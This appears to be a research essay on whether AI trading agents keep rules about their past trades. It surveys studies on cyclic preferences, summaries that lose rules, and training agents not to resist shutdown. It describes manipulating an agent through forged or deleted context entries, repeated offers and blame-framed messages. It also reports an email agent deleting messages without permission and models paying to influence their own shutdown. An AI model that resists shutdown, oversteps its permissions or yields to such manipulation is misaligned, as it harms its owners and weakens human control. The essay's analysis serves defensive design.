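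The agent could combine the two methods. The model would read each contract and fill in a form with fixed fields for the post, duties, start date and salary, and the program would compare the forms. If the agent couldn't tell whether two contracts were the same, it could refuse the trade or ask a person.

Anyone who can alter the record can get around a rule that depends on it. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, the earlier replies in a conversation needn't have come from Claude, because a program can insert them. The model has no other memory of the conversation to compare them with. If a trader deleted the entry for A, the agent would buy A back. A rival who wanted B could add a false entry showing that the agent had already held B on better terms, and the agent would refuse B.

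Only the program that carries out the trades should be able to write to the ledger, and it should add entries without changing old ones. The model's own notes don't meet this standard, because the model can edit them and the trader can try to persuade it to do so.

### Asking the model or checking the trade

A programmer can ask the model to follow the rule, or write code that blocks any trade the rule forbids. Wang and colleagues tested an improved version of the first approach, in which a small second model copied any standing instructions from each user message to a separate list, which the program attached to the summary. The lists kept more than 90 per cent of the instructions, and the main model followed them in 93 to 96 per cent of test questions.

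That is a big improvement, but a trader can exploit the remaining failures. Suppose the agent correctly refuses A− 95 per cent of the time, independently each time. The dean will need 20 attempts on average, and he loses nothing when the agent refuses. Models can also break a rule they have just read. When Wang and colleagues repeated an instruction not to act without permission, an email agent still deleted messages in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30.

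A check in program code would work like this:

1. The model proposes a trade but has no power to carry it out.
2. The program identifies the kind of contract on offer and works out how much money the account would have left.
3. It looks up that kind of contract in the ledger. If the account holds it now or has held it before, and would be no better off this time, the program blocks the trade.
4. Otherwise, the program makes the trade and records it in the same step.

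When the model proposes to buy A−, the program finds that the account once held A and had $20 more. It blocks the trade even if the model no longer has a record of the rule or the first swap, or if the dean's arguments led it to propose paying. Whether an AI system follows the rule therefore depends on the program as well as the model, so the same model could lose money in one company's agent but not in another's.

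The turned-down rule is harder to check. The program needs a record of every offer, including those the agent refuses, so traders must not be able to make offers to the agent privately. It also needs data on which options the agent ranks below the ones it turned down. For an egg and an album, a programmer could write down the agent's preferences in advance. With thousands of contracts, the program would probably have to get the comparisons by querying the model, and the check would be only as reliable as the model's answers.

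Even the simpler check works only if every trade goes through it. If the model can accept an offer by email, and the account's owner has to honour what it writes, the dean will use email to avoid the check. The check also can't recognise a good reason to go back, such as the assistant posts being abolished, so the programmer may want to let someone approve exceptions. That person should be hard for the dean to persuade.

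## How AI agents have kept to past decisions in tests

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test of these rules. In that test, an experimenter would find a language model with circular preferences or preferential gaps, offer it the dean's three swaps, and then repeat the offers with the earlier swaps deleted from its context. Researchers have instead tested separately whether models choose in circles, whether they stick to an earlier answer they can see, and whether they keep following their instructions over a long run.

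An agent may break a rule that depends on its past choices because its record of them is missing or wrong. It may also have an accurate record but fail to check it, overlook the relevant entry, or read the entry and trade anyway. A better record helps only when the original was missing or wrong.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes measuring how much money a trader could in principle extract from a model. The experimenter gives the model a budget and a list of prices, records what it buys, and repeats this with other prices. Suppose that on Mondays, when tea costs $2 and coffee $1, the model spends $10 on four teas and two coffees. On Tuesdays the prices are swapped, and it spends $10 on two teas and four coffees. On each day it could have bought the other day's basket for $8. A trader could therefore buy each basket on the day it costs $8, sell it to the model for $10 on the other day,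 and make $4 a week. This kind of measure would show how much a model needs a rule about its past choices, but we would still have to test whether the model could follow one.

### Whether models choose in circles

Some recent models choose in circles, for example preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, though how often depends heavily on the question. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories about wrongdoing and had them pick the worse one. The stories covered seven kinds of wrong, such as disloyalty, at six levels of severity. Each model saw every pair in both orders, which made twelve sets of choices per model and sixty in all. In 36 sets, a single ranking fitted the model's more probable choice in every pair, while in the other 24 those choices included at least one circle. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent,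 with a single ranking fitting ten of its twelve sets.

Swapping the order of the two stories changed the ranking or the circles in 26 of 30 cases, and at one level of severity it nearly reversed Grok's ranking. A trader could exploit this even if the model had a perfect ranking for each order. If the model tends to pick whichever contract the trader names first, he can sell it C by naming C first, and then sell it A again by naming A first.

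When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over its twelve sets, the answers formed a ranking for four of the five models, and the four rankings were nearly the same. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Studies that report one ranking per model may therefore have hidden circular preferences by averaging. Averaging doesn't help an agent, because it has to answer one offer at a time.

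The experiment had two limits. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and took each choice from the probabilities for the model's first token, and a model that reasons before it answers may do better. The model also only judged which of two stories was worse, and didn't have to pay to swap one option for another.

These circles might be only noise from a model that has one ranking and sometimes errs. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea on seven models with public weights. The models compared fifty jokes, fifty people in the path of a runaway car, fifty cities by population and fifty isotopes by half-life. They were given every pair in both orders and in four wordings.

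If a model has one ranking plus random error, and picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models Chawla and colleagues tested violated this condition by more than random error could explain in nearly every combination of model and task. They still did so when the wording and order were fixed. For example, when GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

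Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers come from a mixture of several rankings, each consistent in itself. A trader could still exploit such a model if it kept no record of its past choices. Suppose it ranks A above B half the time and B above A the other half. The trader can move it from A to B and back, charging a fee each time, by repeating each offer until the model accepts. The owner of the Fabergé egg who tosses a coin can be exploited in the same way.

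In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found fewer cycles in models' choices. They had twelve models choose between investments, each described by an expected return and a measure of risk, and the models ranked them with perfect or nearly perfect consistency. Moving an investment to another place on the list or adding a clearly worse third one could change how strongly a model favoured an investment, but this affected choices only when two investments were nearly equal. Buchanan and Foster warn that a counterparty could use repeated trades to take money from a model whose choices cycled, but they didn't offer the models a series of trades.

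In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested models as judges of long written answers, the rate of circles was 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. *Utility Engineering* (2025) drew random groups of three options and found that the chance of a circle fell as models grew, to below 1 per cent in the largest models of the time. That rate is reassuring if the aim is to describe a model's values, but less so if the model is trading someone's money. A hundred options contain 161,700 groups of three, so even a rate of half a per cent would leave about 800 circles, and a trader could exploit the model with just one of them.

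A money pump against a model may need only one good instead of three. When asked in neutral wording to price a ceramic mug, every model in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) named a lower price for selling than for buying, the reverse of the endowment effect.

Suppose a model would buy the mug for up to $6 and sell it for anything over $5. A trader could sell it the mug for $5.90 and buy it back for $5.10, leaving the model 80 cents poorer. The no-worse-return rule would block the second trade, because it would return the model to having no mug, with less money than it started with. But these models only stated prices. In an actual trade, a model that could see it had just paid $5.90 might refuse to sell for less.

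Models also have trouble with preferential gaps, at least with other people's. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), a model reads a description of someone's preferences and compares two bundles of goods. When the description didn't rank the bundles, two models almost never gave the correct answer, that they couldn't decide, even when the description was in ordinary language. They were right every time on matching pairs that the description did rank. They were also much better at noticing when an item was missing from the description altogether than at recognizing unranked bundles.

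Here the record was complete, and the error was in reading it. The same error could occur in a program that enforces the turned-down rule by querying a model about its owner's preferences. If the owner can't rank the egg and the album, but the model wrongly ranks the egg higher, the program will forbid the album once the agent has turned down the egg.

### Seeing an earlier answer

A Google DeepMind study, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to testing a model with and without a history of its choices. The researchers had Google's Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it the answer and reliability of another model, which they had made up, and let it choose again. Sometimes Gemma could see its first answer, and sometimes "xx" replaced it.

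| What the second prompt contained | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice, on average | Changed 13.1% of answers | Changed 32.5% |
| Advice for the other option | Changed 39.2% | Changed 85.0% |

When the prompt showed Gemma's first answer and included no advice, Gemma never changed that answer. Kumaran and colleagues found the same tendency to stick to a visible answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview. Showing the answer caused the effect, because nothing else in the prompt had changed.

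An agent with this tendency would do quite well against the dean. Having swapped A for C and C for B, it would see that it had just chosen B and might keep B, as the no-worse-return rule requires. But the same tendency could make it keep a bad contract when someone offered a better one, because the tendency works against any change, not just the trades the rule forbids.

Contrary advice can also overcome this tendency. Gemma changed nearly two in five of its visible answers when advice contradicted them. The prompt allowed changes, and taking advice about latitudes can be sensible, but Gemma gave contrary advice too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as the advice's stated reliability justified. Advice that agreed with it had almost exactly the right effect. A dean who keeps telling the agent that it chose wrongly might therefore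 persuade it to change its choice, even if it can read its whole history.

Kumaran and colleagues also falsified the record by replacing the model's correct answer to an easy question, which of two numbers was even, with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when its real answer was visible, so it had evidently reconsidered the question and wasn't just copying. But in about a quarter of cases, it kept a wrong answer that it had never given. A false record of which contract a model used to hold would be harder to catch, because the model couldn't check it the way it can check whether a number is even.

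### Keeping to a policy over a long run

A trading agent with unchanged instructions may trade differently depending on how someone talks to it. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a language-model agent trades in a simulated market where some clients have stop-loss orders, which automatically close a position once the price reaches a set level. A counterparty, UBS, sends the agent 58 messages per episode, including requests to trade in a particular direction. The study ran ten episodes for each way of framing the messages and scored sixty requests.

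| How UBS framed its messages | Agent traded as requested | Simulated losses to clients |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | $0.76 million |
| Gain | 10% | $1.21 million |
| Credit | 18% | $1.27 million |
| Loss | 25% | $1.77 million |
| Blame | 33% | $2.81 million |

Most of the difference between the effects of loss and gain messages came early in the episodes. At the January 7 request, 75 per cent of agents that received messages about losses complied, compared with 45 per cent of those that received messages about gains. At the January 12 request, the figures were 80 and 40 per cent. The gap shrank with each later request.

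The agent had the same trading instructions under every framing, so the fault lay in how it applied them, not in a lost record. It might have made some of the trades anyway, since the experiment counted any trade in the requested direction, whatever the agent's reasons. But that wouldn't explain why mentioning blame produced more than six times as many trades as neutral wording. Given this effect, the dean would presumably learn to tell Mr. S. that the college will blame him if he keeps contract B.

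An agent can also fail by following a record that is wrong. *MerchantBench* (2026) has agents run a simulated online shop for a year. On day 282, one agent, built on the model Qwen3.7-Max, misremembered day 285 as the end of the run. It stopped filling empty places in its catalogue, although 83 days remained, and corrected the mistake only after day 285 had passed. A similar mistake in a trading record, such as a false note that the agent had never held A, could last much longer because no later date would reveal it.

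Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench* (2025), an earlier, similar test, has agents run a simulated vending machine. Each task is very simple, but the agents' performance often got worse over a long run, though today's models are much stronger than those of early 2025. Performance could decline because an agent lost its records, stopped consulting them or ignored them, and a falling score doesn't show which. To find the cause in a trading agent, an experimenter would have to check, for each bad trade, what the agent's notes contained and whether it had opened them.

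### Rules that have to survive a summary

Salle and colleagues tested compaction and found that summaries of long conversations tend to lose instructions about what an agent must not do. For models with context windows of a million tokens, forcing a summary at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens hardly changed their task scores, so a developer who looked only at the scores could easily miss that the rules had gone. In our example, the agent would still read contracts and complete swaps competently while paying the dean.

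Salle and colleagues also tried saving the whole conversation to a file before each summary. Neither this nor any other method consistently beat the model's ordinary summary. Since the file preserves the full record, any remaining difficulty lies in using it. An agent will search an old file only if it suspects that something is missing, and an agent that has forgotten the no-worse-return rule has no reason to look up what it used to hold.

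Agents can also become less likely to follow a rule that is still in their context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from the loss of rules that it attributes to compaction, which removes them altogether. It cites a 2026 study by Gamage in which agents broke prohibitions more often as a conversation grew. Gamage attributes this to the model having to spread its attention over more text.

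We could tell these two failures apart by checking whether the rule was still in the model's input when the agent broke it. If the rule was gone, the record failed, and the program should restore the rule after every summary. Otherwise, the model overlooked the rule or didn't follow it, and a better summary won't help. The email agent tested by Wang and colleagues probably had the second problem, because it sometimes deleted messages even after the researchers repeated the instruction not to.

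Some programs reserve a place for rules. One of the summary prompts that Wang and colleagues compared, from a program called Pi, has seven fixed sections, including one for "any constraints, preferences, or requirements mentioned by user". The no-worse-return rule would fit there, but the fact that the agent once held contract A would not, because it is neither a constraint nor something the user mentioned. A programmer who adapted this prompt for trading would want to add a section for past holdings.

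### Agents trained to have gaps

Thornley and his colleagues have trained agents to have preferential gaps, but those agents keep no record of their past choices. The researchers aim to produce AI systems that don't resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that, under the conditions of one of Thornley's theorems, an agent will prevent its own shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying on. Such theorems assume that the agent has complete preferences. An agent with a preferential gap between an earlier and a later shutdown might not care which it gets.

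Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried to train agents to have such gaps. An earlier study, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, had used only simple agents. In the 2026 study, agents collect coins on a small grid before they are shut down, and can press a button to delay the shutdown. Typically, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button, or a coin worth 4 by pressing it. An agent with ordinary rewards learns to press the button every time.

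Cullen and colleagues instead had each agent play the same grid 32 times and reduced its reward for repeating itself. They multiplied the reward for each run by

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k),

where i is the number of the run, a is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. For a language model they set λ to 0.8. With two lengths, the first run earns the full reward. On the second run, the multiplier is about 0.89 if the agent repeats the first length and 1.12 if it changes. If it has chosen the same length nine times in a row, doing so a tenth time earns only 0.37 of the reward.

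The training program keeps the record of which run lengths the agent chose before, because the agent must not know them. If it could remember, it could alternate between short and long runs and collect the higher rewards without choosing at random. Because it can't, it does best by choosing each length half the time. The agents that move around the grid see the grid's original layout next to the current one, but they can learn from this only how the present run began.

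Cullen and colleagues largely succeeded in training agents to choose evenly between short and long runs. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and gave it 1,000 new problems. It chose the short run 564 times and the long run 436 times, and always took the best coin for the length it had chosen. When trained with ordinary rewards, the same model chose the long run all 1,000 times. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how evenly an agent chooses between the lengths, the language model scored 0.97 with the new training, and agents that moved around unfamiliar grids scored about 0.75 with it.

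Cullen and colleagues define a lack of preference as choosing at random, which an indifferent agent might do too. But the language model also seems to pass the small-bonus test for a preferential gap. It chose long and short runs at nearly equal rates, even though the coin for the long run was always worth more, by an amount that varied from problem to problem.

A trader could exploit an agent like this in the same way as the egg owner who tosses a coin. Suppose the agent has a short run with a coin worth 2, and the trader offers to swap it for a long run with a coin worth 4. If the agent accepts, he offers to swap the long run for a short run with a coin worth 1. The agent has no preference between the long run and either short run, so it may accept both swaps and end up with a worse short run than it had. The turned-down rule forbids the second swap, but to follow it the agent would need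 to know what it gave up in the first. Nobody has tested this with these agents. The button on their grids disappears once they press it, so they can't go back.

Agents trained without memory could still be given a record of their choices later. A developer could train an agent to choose at random between short and long runs, then add a record of the options it rejects during each series of trades. But an agent that has learned to ignore run lengths when choosing might also ignore them in the record, so the developer would have to test whether the agent uses it.

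The team has also tested whether such agents would give something up to influence when they are shut down, which is close to the test that Petersen and Wentworth discussed. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a setting unlike their training, where influencing the shutdown meant giving something up, Qwen's average probability of influencing it fell from 0.62 before the training to 0.30 after it, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Before the training, influencing the shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the problems. Afterwards, it was the most likely choice on 1 per cent of problems for Qwen and almost none for Llama.

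The models didn't need to remember anything to pass this test, so a missing record can't explain the remaining cases. The training hadn't fully carried over to the new setting. Those cases matter more if the opportunity keeps coming back. An agent with an independent 30 per cent chance of paying each time will take between three and four opportunities, on average, to pay for the first time.
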